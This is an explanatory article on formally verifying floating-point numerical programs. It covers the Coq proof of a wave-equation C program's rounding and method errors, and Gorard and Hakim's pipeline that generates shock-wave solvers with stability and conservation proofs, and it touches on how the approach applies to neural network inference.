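# Machine-checked proofs of floating-point code: from equation solvers to trained neural networks

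## What a machine-checked proof about numerical code says

Numerical software calculates with approximate numbers to forecast weather, simulate fluids and plasmas, and run trained neural networks. Formally verifying such a program means proving that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. In a machine-checked proof, another program checks every step, so readers don't have to check thousands of lines of argument themselves. Researchers have produced such proofs for several programs that solve physical equations, including the small C program in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011). Neural networks run on the same arithmetic, so part of the method should carry over to them. It is less clear how much, because trained numbers determine a network's behaviour and no equation specifies those numbers.

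The usual alternative to proof is testing. In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write fast code for graphics processors, held a public competition for QR factorization, a standard matrix operation. The five highest-ranked entries passed every accuracy test in the competition. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, ran these five on 1,050 further cases from the organisers' input generator. The winner failed 155 cases and the fifth-placed entry failed 357. The entry with the fewest failures still failed three, while the much slower standard routine passed them all. A proved error bound, unlike a test set, covers every input that satisfies its assumptions.

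### Rounded arithmetic

A computer has a fixed number of bits for each number, so it can only approximate most real numbers. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation: they store a fixed number of significant digits and a power of the base. Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains the standard example, the decimal 0.1. Its binary digits repeat forever, so in the common 32-bit format, which keeps 24 binary digits, 0.1 falls between two representable numbers. The nearer one is about 0.1000000015.

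Melquiond (2011) shows how small rounding errors can accumulate. A program that adds 0.1 to a running total 864,000 times in 32-bit arithmetic ends at 87,145.8 instead of 86,400. The error in representing 0.1 adds only about 0.001 to the total. Nearly all the rest comes from rounding the total after each addition. Once the total passes 65,536, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/128 apart, so each addition of 0.1 actually adds 13/128, or about 0.1016, and the errors build up instead of cancelling.

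Rounding does follow rules. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point hardware, prescribes the result of each basic operation down to the last bit, and this makes it possible to prove things about rounded programs at all. Most proofs use a simpler consequence of the standard:

computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b) × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

Here ∘ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one rounded operation. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 in 100 million. Some authors call u machine epsilon, while others use that name for 2u. The model applies only when no result grows too large for the format or shrinks too close to zero. Fountoulakis and colleagues point out that the relative-error bound does not cover a nonzero result that rounds to zero.

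Small relative errors in single operations do not guarantee a small error at the end, and the order of operations can decide the matter. Gorard and Hakim (2025), in *Shock with Confidence*, give this pair:

(10³⁰ − 10³⁰) + 1 = 1

10³⁰ + (−10³⁰ + 1) = 0

On the second line the computer has to round −10³⁰ + 1 before it goes on. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 10³⁰ are about 140 trillion apart, so the 1 is lost. The relative error of that addition is one part in 10³⁰, far below the unit roundoff, and the next addition is exact, but the final answer is completely wrong. Regrouping a sum, which ordinary algebra allows, produces a different calculation in floating-point arithmetic, so a theorem about one grouping may not hold for another.

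### Proof assistants and what they leave to trust

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Widely used proof assistants include Rocq (until recently called Coq), Lean and Isabelle/HOL. *Mechanical and User-friendly Lemmas for Lagrange finite elements and floating-point Errors* (Boldo, 2025) describes the design principle behind them, the de Bruijn criterion, which is that the correctness of the whole system should depend on a very small "kernel" that only checks proofs.

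Once the kernel has checked a proof, its origin doesn't matter. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that bugs in the software that searches for a proof can do no harm, provided the kernel checks the result. This is a large part of why machine-written proofs are usable. The Lean library of numerical analysis that Fountoulakis and colleagues built with AI agents runs to 1.7 million lines, far more than anyone will review by hand. Kernels can also have bugs, and a few that could let a false theorem through entered Lean's kernel during the move to version 4. One remedy is to write a second checker and run the same proof through it. According to Lean's chronicle, a public benchmark of independent checkers went live in April 2026.

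The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what its readers think it means. It includes the kernel and the axioms, and the axioms are easy to inspect. Lean's reference manual describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. A finished proof should rest on at most three standard axioms, and a gap in the argument appears as an extra axiom on the list. Kellison and Appel (2022) ran Coq's version of this command on their proof in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations* and found 6 axioms of classical logic and 74 about the machine's built-in numbers. The 74 came with a software package they had installed, and appeared on the list whether or not the proof used them.

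A proof about a C program also depends on assumptions outside the logic. It assumes a mathematical model of what C means, another of how the processor rounds, and a compiler that translates faithfully. The compiler assumption can be removed, because Appel and Bertot (2020) note that their verified C code can be compiled with CompCert, which has its own correctness proof. Proofs about neural networks tend to need more assumptions. Lean's kernel cannot check proofs about the language's fast built-in floating-point numbers, so *TorchLean* (2026), a system for writing networks in Lean, treats those numbers, the graphics-processor code and the vendors' libraries as components to trust or to validate separately.

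The specification is also part of the trusted base. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but no kernel can check that the statement expresses what its author meant, which is a matter of judgement. Fountoulakis and colleagues have separate AI agents compare each formal statement with its textbook source, in both directions, but acknowledge that separate reviewers can make the same mistake.

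### Four things a proof can be about

A claim that someone has "verified" a numerical method is ambiguous until one knows what the theorem describes. In *Formally Verified Numerical Methods*, a project poster from November 2024, Appel and Bindel arrange the possibilities in four levels. The first is the mathematical problem, typically an equation. The second is the algorithm in exact real arithmetic, the third is the same algorithm with every operation rounded, and the fourth is the C program. The gaps between neighbouring levels correspond to what Appel and Bindel call discretization error, round-off error and program bugs. Discretization error, also called method error, arises because the algorithm takes finite steps where the equation describes continuous change, so the result would be slightly wrong even in exact arithmetic.

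Kellison and Appel's proof, which the poster uses as an example, covers every level for a weight bouncing on a spring. The C program computes the weight's position q and momentum p over 1,000 time steps of length 1/32, using the leapfrog scheme.

| Object of proof | In the spring example | Distance from the object above |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | dq/dt = p, dp/dt = −q | – |
| Algorithm in real arithmetic | 1,000 exact leapfrog steps | Method error, at most 0.0306 |
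| Rounded algorithm | The same steps with 32-bit numbers | Rounding error, at most 0.00014 |
| Program | A short C function | None: it performs the same operations in the same order |

The triangle inequality combines these into one bound. The distance from the true motion to the computed one is at most the distance from the true motion to the exact algorithm's result, plus the distance from that result to the rounded one. Kellison and Appel obtain a total of at most 0.0308, for a motion of size 1.

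Both bounds come from the same recipe. One first bounds the error that a single step can introduce, starting from correct values. For the method this is h³, where h is the step length, or about 0.00003. For rounding it is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. One then bounds how much a step can stretch errors already present, here by a factor σ of at most 1.0000039. After N steps the total is at most

(method error per step + rounding error per step) × (1 + σ + σ² + … + σᴺ⁻¹)

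Because σ is so close to 1, the sum over 1,000 steps is barely more than 1,000. If σ were 1.1, the sum would be so large that the theorem would be useless. A good bound on the error of each operation is therefore of little use without control over how errors spread.

Bounding the rounding error risks a circular argument, because rounding errors are larger when the numbers are larger, and the numbers may grow because of accumulated errors. Kellison and Appel avoid this by assuming that position and momentum stay between −1.0041 and 1.0041, deriving a rounding bound from that assumption, and then proving that with this bound position and momentum do stay in that range. Proving the link to the C program is easier. It requires almost no knowledge of floating-point arithmetic, and none of real numbers, since one only has to show that the program carries out the listed operations. The example is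 deliberately simple (its equation has an exact solution, so the program isn't needed to solve it), and Kellison and Appel expect that a different equation would take substantial new effort.

Many proofs cover an algorithm in exact arithmetic, not the floating-point code that runs. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster, 2025) verifies bisection, which finds a zero of a function by repeatedly halving an interval on which the function changes sign. It proves that the program halts with a point within the requested tolerance of a zero, and gives the exact number of halvings needed. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not guarantee that the same loop halts in floating point. If the loop ran with 32-bit numbers, looking for a zero near 1,000 with a tolerance of 0.00001, it could not reach that tolerance because neighbouring 32-bit numbers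 there are about 0.00006 apart. The interval would shrink to two neighbours, their midpoint would round to one of them, and the loop would never end.

### What a solver should get right

The spring has just two changing numbers. A fluid fills space, so a solver for it divides space into a grid of cells and keeps a few numbers for each. The equations for fluids and many kinds of wave are conservation laws, in which the amount of something in a region, mass for instance, changes only through what flows across the region's edge. The finite-volume update, which Gorard and Hakim use throughout, applies this rule to each cell:

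new cell value = old cell value − (Δt / Δx) × (flux through right face − flux through left face)

Δt is the time step, Δx is the cell width, and a flux is the rate at which the quantity crosses a face from left to right. Finite-volume solvers differ mostly in how they estimate the fluxes from the values in nearby cells.

Conservation, for a solver, means that the total on the grid changes only by what crosses the outer boundary. The form of the update guarantees this in real arithmetic. Two neighbouring cells share a face, and whatever leaves one through that face enters the other. Adding up all the cells therefore cancels the interior fluxes, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and leaves only the fluxes at the two ends. The interior fluxes cancel however the solver computed them, even if they are bad estimates. In floating-point arithmetic, the computer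 rounds each cell's new value separately, so the total can drift slightly.

Stability means that errors and oscillations do not grow without limit as the solver steps forward. Take the simplest case, a pattern that moves right at constant speed a, and let each face's flux be a times the value in the cell to its left. Write ν for aΔt/Δx, the number of cells the pattern crosses in one step. The update becomes

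new value = (1 − ν) × old value + ν × old value of the left neighbour

If ν is between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average, so no new value can be above the highest old value or below the lowest. If ν is 2, the weights are −1 and 2, and a ripple that alternates between +1 and −1 from cell to cell triples at every step. Rounding errors alone could start such a ripple. The requirement that ν be at most 1, where a is the speed of the fastest wave, is the CFL condition (after Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy). It means that information may cross at most one cell per step. With cells a metre wide and sound travelling at 340 metres a second, the time step can be at most about 3 milliseconds. The unstable version with ν equal to 2 still conserves the total exactly in real arithmetic, so a proof of conservation is no evidence of stability.

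The solution must also be physically valid, which means obeying constraints such as positive density and non-decreasing entropy. Solutions of nonlinear equations can develop shock waves, where density or pressure jumps abruptly, and the equation alone may then have several solutions. Gorard and Hakim warn that some methods converge to one that is mathematically correct but in which total entropy falls, which cannot happen in a real fluid. The specification therefore has to include some thermodynamics as well as the conservation law. A physicist could still write all of these requirements down before any code exists.

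### Inference code and weights

A neural network's inference code is the program that computes its output from its input and its weights. Most of the work happens in layers of the form

output = f(W × input + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets (also learned, and usually counted among the weights), and f is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number, such as replacing negative values by zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The arithmetic consists of matrix products, additions and simple functions, all of which a solver might use too.

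The perceptron, an early and very small network that Bryant and colleagues also study, clearly shows the different roles of the code and the learned numbers. It multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds the products and a learned offset, and returns the sign of the total. The code can be written as a loop of a few lines. Whether it separates spam from ordinary mail or healthy cells from diseased ones depends entirely on the learned numbers, which someone could replace without changing the code.

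A weight-independent property follows from the code alone. For example, if a program adds up n products of weights and inputs, rounding changes the result by at most roughly n × u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the unit roundoff. This holds for any order of addition, as long as nothing overflows or underflows. For 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 0.00006 times that sum. The size of the bound varies with the weights, but one proof covers them all. A weight-specific property, such as a network recognising every stop sign, may hold for one trained set of weights and fail for the next, so someone has to check it again after every round of training.

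Proving a property of specific weights also requires deciding which property to check. Fountoulakis and colleagues, drawing on work by Krentsel and co-authors, observe that verification becomes more tractable when "intent is fixed by an authoritative artifact". Known error bounds fix the intent for matrix computations, and the equation fixes it for a solver. For the perceptron, Bryant and colleagues use the labelled examples. Training halts with weights that classify every example correctly if and only if some flat boundary separates the two classes. This specification covers only those examples, but people train networks for use on other inputs. A few networks, such as those that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, come with written requirements. Many don't, which leaves open the question of what their weights should be checked against.

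## A wave-equation program proved down to its rounding errors

One equation describes the motion of a vibrating string, and textbooks have long covered the usual way of solving it, so a program that computes this motion has about as complete a specification as a numerical program can get. In *Trusting Computations*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012) proved that a C program for this equation returns the string's displacement to within a stated error, which includes both the method's error and rounding error. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a partial differential equation, meaning one with rates of change in both space and time. The same program appears in the team's 2011 report, *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*.

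### The scheme

Let y be the sideways displacement of the string at position x and time t, and let c be the speed of waves along it. The equation is

∂²y/∂t² = c² × ∂²y/∂x²

so each point accelerates in proportion to the curvature of the string there. Both ends stay at zero, and the string starts at rest in a given shape.

The program divides the string into cells of width Δx and moves forward in time steps of Δt. Write p(i, k) for the displacement it calculates at grid point i after k steps. Differences between neighbouring values stand in for the derivatives:

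acceleration ≈ (p(i, k+1) − 2p(i, k) + p(i, k−1)) / Δt²

curvature ≈ (p(i+1, k) − 2p(i, k) + p(i−1, k)) / Δx²

Putting these into the equation and solving for the newest value gives the scheme:

p(i, k+1) = 2p(i, k) − p(i, k−1) + ν² × (p(i+1, k) − 2p(i, k) + p(i−1, k))

Here ν is again the number of cells a wave crosses in one step, cΔt/Δx. The scheme is explicit, because the right-hand side contains only values the program already has. The first step uses a slightly different formula because it has no earlier value to subtract.

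### Convergence in exact arithmetic

The first part of the proof assumes exact arithmetic and shows that the scheme converges, meaning that its results approach the true solution as the grid gets finer. This requires proving that the scheme is consistent and stable.

A scheme is consistent if the true solution satisfies its formula up to an error that vanishes as the steps shrink. For this scheme, the error shrinks in proportion to Δx² + Δt², which makes it second-order. The proof expands the solution in Taylor series up to degree four, so the theorem applies only to smooth solutions and doesn't cover, for example, a string plucked to a sharp corner.

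For stability, Boldo and colleagues use a grid version of the string's energy, with a kinetic and a potential part. In exact arithmetic the scheme keeps this energy constant, and it satisfies

½ × (1 − ν²) × (sum over the grid of velocity² × Δx) ≤ energy

If ν is below 1, a constant energy limits how fast any part of the grid can move, so oscillations cannot grow without limit. The inequality gives no such bound when ν is above 1, because its left side is then negative. The proof requires a slightly stricter form of the CFL condition, ν ≤ 1 − ξ for some positive ξ, and the constant in the final error bound grows like 1/ξ. The C program accepts ξ as small as 2⁻⁵⁰, where the theorem still holds but the bound is far too large to be useful. Fourier analysis, a popular alternative to the energy argument, would have needed a large body of theory that Coq did not yet have.

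The method error itself satisfies the scheme, with the leftovers acting as a small outside force. The energy argument limits the effect of this force, so the method error is at most a constant times Δx² + Δt². Halving both steps cuts this bound to a quarter.

The formal proof also exposed a gap in the usual argument on paper. Textbook proofs bound the error by O(Δx²), meaning at most some constant times Δx², without specifying whether the same constant works at every point of the string. If each point could have a different constant, the constants might have no upper limit as the grid gets finer, and the conclusion would not follow. Boldo and colleagues had to define a uniform version with a single constant, whose value Coq could then extract automatically from the finished proof.

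### Adding up the rounding errors

The simplest way to bound rounding errors, assuming the worst at every operation, fails on this program. After k steps, it gives a bound proportional to 2ᵏ × 2⁻⁵³, which reaches 1 after 53 steps. The proof assumes that the string never moves further than 1 from rest, so by then the bound allows an error about as large as the string's greatest possible displacement.

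The trouble lies in the minus sign in front of p(i, k−1). Suppose every grid point has the same error. The bracket multiplied by ν² then cancels, and the error follows the rule

next = 2 × current − previous

which continues 0, 1 with 2, 3, 4 and so on. An analysis that keeps only the sizes of errors loses the subtraction, so its bound at least doubles each time. A usable bound has to keep track of signs.

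Boldo and colleagues start with the local error δ(i, k), the rounding error the program makes in calculating one new value from the values it has stored. They prove

|δ(i, k)| ≤ 78 × 2⁻⁵²

or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, for 64-bit numbers. This requires the stored values to lie between −2 and 2, and the stored ν² to be within 2⁻⁴⁹ of the true one.

Now let E(i, k) be the accumulated error, the stored value minus the one that exact arithmetic would have given. Subtracting the exact scheme from the rounded one leaves

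E(i, k+1) = 2E(i, k) − E(i, k−1) + ν² × (E(i+1, k) − 2E(i, k) + E(i−1, k)) + δ(i, k+1)

This is the same scheme with δ added at each step. The subtraction gives this result because the scheme is linear, meaning that it only multiplies the displacements by fixed numbers and adds the results. A rounding error therefore spreads in the same way however the string is moving, and the effects of separate errors add together.

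Since the coefficients are known, one can calculate in advance how a single error spreads. Take ν² = ½ and an error of 1 at one grid point. One step later the errors around that point are ½, 1, ½, and after another step they are ¼, 1, ½, 1, ¼. The totals are 1, 2 and 3. Writing λ(j, l) for the error j cells away after l steps, the accumulated error is

E(i, k) = sum of λ(j, l) × δ(i − j, k − l), over l from 0 to k and j from −l to l

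(At the fixed ends, the proof continues the string as a mirror image with the opposite sign, which keeps the error there at zero.) The λ values for a given l always add up to l + 1, and none of them is negative. The worst case is therefore the largest local error multiplied by 1 + 2 + … + (k + 1):

|E(i, k)| ≤ 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1) × (k + 2)

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps. It is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ after a thousand steps and 0.009 after a million. The program's specification allows at most 7,598,581 steps, where the bound reaches ½.

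That limit helps resolve a circular dependency like the one in the spring example. The local bound assumes that stored values stay between −2 and 2. Each stored value is the true displacement, at most 1 in magnitude, plus the method error and the rounding error. The proof shows step by step that these two errors together never add more than 1.

One step in this argument, that no λ is negative, is proved only on paper. It follows from a theorem about sums of Jacobi polynomials, a family of functions from classical analysis. Boldo and colleagues judged that formalizing the theorem in Coq would take far too much work for a technical detail, so they assumed the step as an axiom. Without the axiom, they could have bounded the absolute values of λ instead, which would have given a result only about four times worse. But they warn that the λ values of other schemes may change sign.

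### From the formula to the C code

To connect these theorems to the program, the team wrote the program's specification into the C file as comments. For each floating-point variable, the comments can refer to the value the program stores and the value it would have stored without rounding. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, turns the annotated file into a list of statements to prove. If all of them hold, the program meets its specification.

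There were 150 such statements. Some concern safety: the loops end, no array access falls outside the array, and no calculation overflows. Others concern behaviour, most importantly that the bound on E holds after every pass through the loop. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* reports 149 statements, 105 about safety and 44 about behaviour. Automatic provers proved 94 of the safety statements and 23 of the behaviour statements, and the remaining 32 needed Coq proofs. Gappa, a tool that bounds rounding errors with interval arithmetic, also produces proofs that Coq can check. The results of the general-purpose automatic provers were not rechecked in Coq, so those provers must be trusted, along with Frama-C's translation and Coq's kernel.

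Proving that the code matched the formula was unexpectedly tedious. The program keeps all its values in one large table, and the team had to show that writing one entry leaves every other entry unchanged.

The proof requires a grid fine enough for the convergence theorem, a wave speed that is exactly representable in floating point, and a ν between 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰. The time step must be at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which prevents underflow in the calculation of ν². The functions that reserve memory and calculate the string's initial shape have specifications but no verified code, so whoever supplies them must ensure that they meet those specifications. The proof also assumes that the processor follows IEEE 754 and that the compiler preserves the floating-point operations as written.

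Adding the two kinds of error gives a total of at most

C₁ × (Δx² + Δt²) + C₂ / Δt²

with explicit values for both constants. Smaller steps reduce the method error but need more operations, so the rounding term grows and some grid gives the best guarantee. For a test string with a smooth hump in the middle, the best guarantee was about 0.02, while the errors the team measured were about a million times smaller than the bound. The theorem rules out disaster, but it is a poor estimate of the program's accuracy.

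The proof took several person-months for a program of a few tens of lines. The Coq files contain more than 16,000 lines, of which tools generated slightly less than half, and took about 30 minutes to check. More than 12,000 of those lines deal with rounding and run-time errors, and about 4,000 with convergence. Boldo and colleagues called the effort "huge, if not frightening" and had no plans to repeat it for other equations chosen at random.

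### Later proofs

The general result behind the convergence argument is the Lax equivalence theorem, by which a consistent scheme converges if and only if it is stable. Coq had no proof of it in 2012, so Boldo and colleagues proved the step from consistency and stability to convergence only for their own scheme. A later Coq development proves that step for linear differential equations in general, so new proofs about such equations need not repeat it, and applies it to an example. It covers exact arithmetic but not rounding.

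The proof of Kellison and Appel's spring program, described earlier, does cover rounding, down to the C code. It needed no sum over λ because the program's stretching factor is so close to 1 that a worst-case error bound stays small.

The same group also worked on Jacobi iteration, which solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly improving a guess. Solvers often need this when an equation's unknowns depend on one another within a single time step. *Formalization of Asymptotic Convergence for Stationary Iterative Methods* (2022) proves in Coq that, in exact arithmetic, the iteration converges from any starting guess if and only if the spectral radius of its matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1. *Towards Verified Rounding Error Analysis for Stationary Iterative Methods*, by Kellison, Tekriwal and colleagues, adds rounding for a system of three equations in 32-bit arithmetic,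 but does not yet verify a C program. Each iteration adds a rounding error of at most 0.000015, and these errors accumulate as in the spring example. Here the proof assumes that one iteration can multiply existing errors by a factor of up to exactly 1, so the error bound grows steadily with the number of iterations, although the iteration itself damps errors in the long run. A project poster by Appel (2024) lists a fuller proof, published in 2023 by Tekriwal, Appel and colleagues, of a Jacobi solver's correctness, accuracy and convergence with rounding included.

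Such proofs are still rare. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, and found that only 13 of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern finite precision or the conditioning, stability or convergence of numerical methods. Their own library adds convergence and stability results for finite-volume solvers, but its rounding bounds assume that nothing overflows or underflows, and it is not yet linked to running code, as Coq libraries such as LAProof are. The string proof, though fourteen years older, handles very small numbers, rules out overflow and covers the C source code.

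The string, the spring and the Jacobi iteration are all linear. In a nonlinear solver, such as those Gorard and Hakim generate for shock waves, the effect of a rounding error depends on the state of the fluid when the error occurs, so no fixed table of λ values exists. Phocus, a tool from 2025 that handles nonlinear equations, uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to certify bounds on the values a solver can produce. Those bounds limit the size of the solution but don't measure how far rounding has moved it. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* found existing static analyses of little help with rounding in the string program because they missed the cancellation between errors.

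### Where the proof used the equation

In the string proof, the bound on local rounding error is the step that comes closest to relying on arithmetic alone, but the range of the numbers still came from the wave equation.

| Step | Known equation | Other ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Yes, including the smoothness of its solution | Taylor series |
| Stability | Yes, through the wave speed and the energy | The scheme's formula |
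| Convergence | Yes | Consistency and stability |
| Stored values stay between −2 and 2 | Yes, through the size of the true solution | Both error bounds |
| Local rounding error | Only for the range of the values | Rules of IEEE 754 |
| Sum of the rounding errors | No | A linear formula with known coefficients, and ν below 1 |
| No overflow | Only for the range of the values | Rules of IEEE 754 |
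| Loops end, array accesses are valid | No | The C code |
| The code carries out the formula | No | The C code and the rules of IEEE 754 |

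## A pipeline that generates shock-wave solvers with proofs of stability and conservation

The string proof took several person-months for one linear equation. Gorard and Hakim automated much of this work for a whole class of equations, including nonlinear ones whose solutions form shock waves. Their pipeline, written in Racket, takes a system of equations, generates a C solver for it, and searches for proofs that the solver is stable, conserves the quantities it should and gives physically valid answers. These proofs take far less work than the string proof, but they establish less, because they concern formulas in exact arithmetic and rely on theorems that the pipeline assumes without proof.

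The generated solvers can run on their own or inside Gkeyll, a framework for simulating plasmas and other fluids. Hakim is the lead developer of Gkeyll, whose documentation describes "various core aspects" of its algorithms as formally verified, with symbolic proofs from the Racket prover.

### From an equation to a proof

The user enters the equations as symbolic expressions, one for the flux of each conserved quantity. One of the systems in the paper, the isothermal Euler equations, describes a gas at constant temperature. Its conserved quantities are the density ρ and the momentum m:

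∂ρ/∂t + ∂m/∂x = 0

∂m/∂t + ∂(m²/ρ + c²ρ)/∂x = 0

Here c is the thermal speed, which is also the speed of sound in this gas. The velocity of the gas is w = m/ρ.

The pipeline differentiates each flux with respect to each conserved quantity. The resulting matrix, the Jacobian, describes how small disturbances move. For the isothermal gas, its rows are (0, 1) and (c² − w², 2w), and its eigenvalues are w − c and w + c, the speeds of sound waves travelling against and with the flow. A system is hyperbolic if the eigenvalues are real and there are enough eigenvectors to split any disturbance into separate waves. Distinct real eigenvalues guarantee this, and a system that has them is called strictly hyperbolic.

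Differentiation leaves unsimplified expressions, so the prover applies rewrite rules until it reaches a normal form. For example, Burgers' equation, a one-variable model of how shocks form, has the flux ½q², and the product rule gives the flux's derivative as ½ × (1 × q + q × 1). Dropping the multiplications by 1 and collecting like terms reduces this to q, so each part of the wave moves at a speed equal to its height. If the rules bring both sides of an equation to the same form, the prover has proved the equation. Otherwise, the equation may be false, or the rules may be too weak to prove it.

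Finally, the prover checks conditions that are sufficient for the property. For example, a theorem from numerical analysis might guarantee that a scheme is stable if the eigenvalues are real and the time step is small enough. The prover checks these two conditions but doesn't prove the theorem.

The code generator keeps the order of operations in the user's expressions, and the compiler must too, because regrouping a sum can change a floating-point result. *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (2021) describes a GCC compiler setting that turns on several optimizations, including one that permits regrouping.

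### The Lax–Friedrichs flux

The pipeline offers two ways to estimate the flux through a face between cells. The simpler one is the Lax–Friedrichs flux. If L and R are the states in the cells to the left and right of the face, and F gives the physical flux for a state, then

flux = ½ × (F(L) + F(R)) − (Δx / 2Δt) × (R − L)

The first term averages the two physical fluxes. On its own it would give an unstable scheme. The second term moves material from the fuller cell to the emptier one, which smooths the solution. For a pattern moving at constant speed, with ν again the number of cells it crosses in a step, the update becomes

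new value = ½(1 + ν) × left neighbour + ½(1 − ν) × right neighbour

This is again a weighted average, now for any ν between −1 and 1.

*BEACONS* (2026), which extends the prover to neural networks that solve equations, lists the properties the original prover could establish, including hyperbolicity, stability under the CFL condition, and convexity or local Lipschitz continuity. A function is locally Lipschitz if, over any small range of inputs, its output changes at most in proportion to the change in input. Convex functions, which never curve downwards, have this property. A function is convex if its matrix of second derivatives has no negative eigenvalues anywhere. For the isothermal gas, the eigenvalues for the momentum flux are 0 and 2(1 + w²)/ρ, so the flux is convex while the density is positive.

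### Roe's flux and the jump condition

The Lax–Friedrichs flux smooths all waves equally, which blurs shocks. Roe's flux smooths each wave according to its own speed. At every face it replaces the nonlinear equation by a linear one, using a matrix A calculated from the two neighbouring states:

flux = ½ × (F(L) + F(R)) − ½ × |A| × (R − L)

The matrix |A| has the same eigenvectors as A, and its eigenvalues are the absolute values of A's eigenvalues. For a pattern moving right at constant speed a, the formula reduces to a × L, the flux in the first solver example above.

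A must have real eigenvalues, and it must equal the Jacobian when the two states are the same. It should also satisfy the jump condition:

A × (R − L) = F(R) − F(L)

The version printed in Gorard and Hakim's paper seems to be a misprint of this. The jump condition matters most at shocks. Across a shock moving at speed s, the physical fluxes satisfy F(R) − F(L) = s × (R − L). If the jump condition also holds, then R − L is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue s, and Roe's method treats the shock as a single wave moving at the correct speed.

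The scheme conserves the total for any A because the interior fluxes cancel, so it does not need the jump condition for this, even though that condition is often described as conservation. The flux can be estimated by starting from the left-hand state and adding the effect of the left-moving waves, or by starting from the right-hand state and subtracting the effect of the right-moving waves. The two estimates agree only if the jump condition holds, and Roe's formula is their average.

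For A, Gorard and Hakim use the average of the Jacobians on the two sides:

A = ½ × (J(L) + J(R))

This works whenever the flux is at most quadratic, because the Jacobian then changes at a constant rate along the straight line from L to R. The average of its values at L and R therefore equals its average along the line, as the jump condition requires.

### Four systems of equations

Gorard and Hakim tried the prover on linear advection (a pattern moving at constant speed), Burgers' equation, the isothermal Euler equations and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. A hand calculation shows in which cases the averaged matrix should pass.

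| System | Flux | Wave speeds | Does the averaged matrix satisfy the jump condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear advection | aq | a | Always |
| Burgers' equation | ½q² | q | Always |
| Maxwell's equations | Linear in the fields | Fixed by constants such as the speed of light | Always |
| Isothermal Euler equations | m and m²/ρ + c²ρ | w − c and w + c | Only if the density or the velocity is equal on both sides |

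The prover did not prove eight properties across these systems and the four flux limiters described below. One is the jump condition for the isothermal Euler equations, which Gorard and Hakim nevertheless call unconditionally true. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the condition is false for the averaged matrix, so the prover should not have found a proof.

Let the thermal speed be 1. On the left, the gas has density 1 and momentum 0, so its velocity is 0. On the right, it has density 2 and momentum 2, so its velocity is 1.

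| | Left | Right | Difference or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State (density, momentum) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | Difference (1, 2) |
| Physical flux | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | Difference (2, 3) |
| Jacobian, by rows | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 2) | Average (0, 1), (0.5, 1) |

Multiplying the averaged matrix by the difference in state gives (2, 2.5). The jump condition requires (2, 3).

For any pair of states, the first components agree and the second differ by

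½ × (jump in density) × (jump in velocity)²

The density and velocity both jump at a shock in an isothermal gas, so the averaged matrix violates the condition at every shock, although the mismatch is small for weak shocks.

The eigenvalues can fail too. For the averaged matrix they are

average velocity ± √(c² − (jump in velocity)² / 4)

so they are real only if the velocity jumps by at most twice the thermal speed. With a thermal speed of 1 and velocities of −1.5 and 1.5, they are imaginary, whatever the densities. Positive density is therefore not enough to make the linear problem hyperbolic. A single shock exceeds the limit if it compresses the gas more than about 5.8 times (the exact ratio is 3 + 2√2), and isothermal shocks can be stronger than that.

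The usual remedy is to average the velocities instead of the Jacobians, weighting each by the square root of its density:

w̄ = (√ρ(L) × w(L) + √ρ(R) × w(R)) / (√ρ(L) + √ρ(R))

Putting w̄ into the Jacobian gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, w̄ − c and w̄ + c, are always real. In the example, w̄ is 2 − √2 (about 0.586), and the matrix times (1, 2) is exactly (2, 3). So a Roe solver for this gas can satisfy the jump condition, but it needs a different matrix.

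### Four flux limiters

Both fluxes still blur the solution when the solver treats each cell as uniform. A second-order solver reduces the blurring by giving the solution a slope inside each cell, but near a shock a steep slope can create false peaks and dips. A flux limiter is a function φ(r) that scales the slope, where r is the jump on the upstream side of the cell divided by the jump on the downstream side. If r is negative, the cell is a peak or a dip, and the limiter sets the slope to zero.

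The prover checks for two properties. The first is symmetry, φ(r)/r = φ(1/r), which means that the limiter treats rising and falling stretches of the solution alike. The second is that the scheme is second-order and total variation diminishing (TVD). A TVD scheme never increases the total variation, which is the sum of the sizes of all jumps between neighbouring cells, so it cannot add oscillations.

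| Limiter | φ(r) for positive r | Symmetric | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minmod | min(r, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonized-centred | min(2r, ½(1 + r), 2) | Yes | Yes |
| Superbee | max(min(2r, 1), min(r, 2)) | Yes | No |
| Van Leer | 2r / (1 + r) | Yes | Yes |

The entries in the table come from checking the formulas by hand, not from the prover. For van Leer's limiter, for example, φ(1/r) and φ(r)/r both equal 2/(r + 1).

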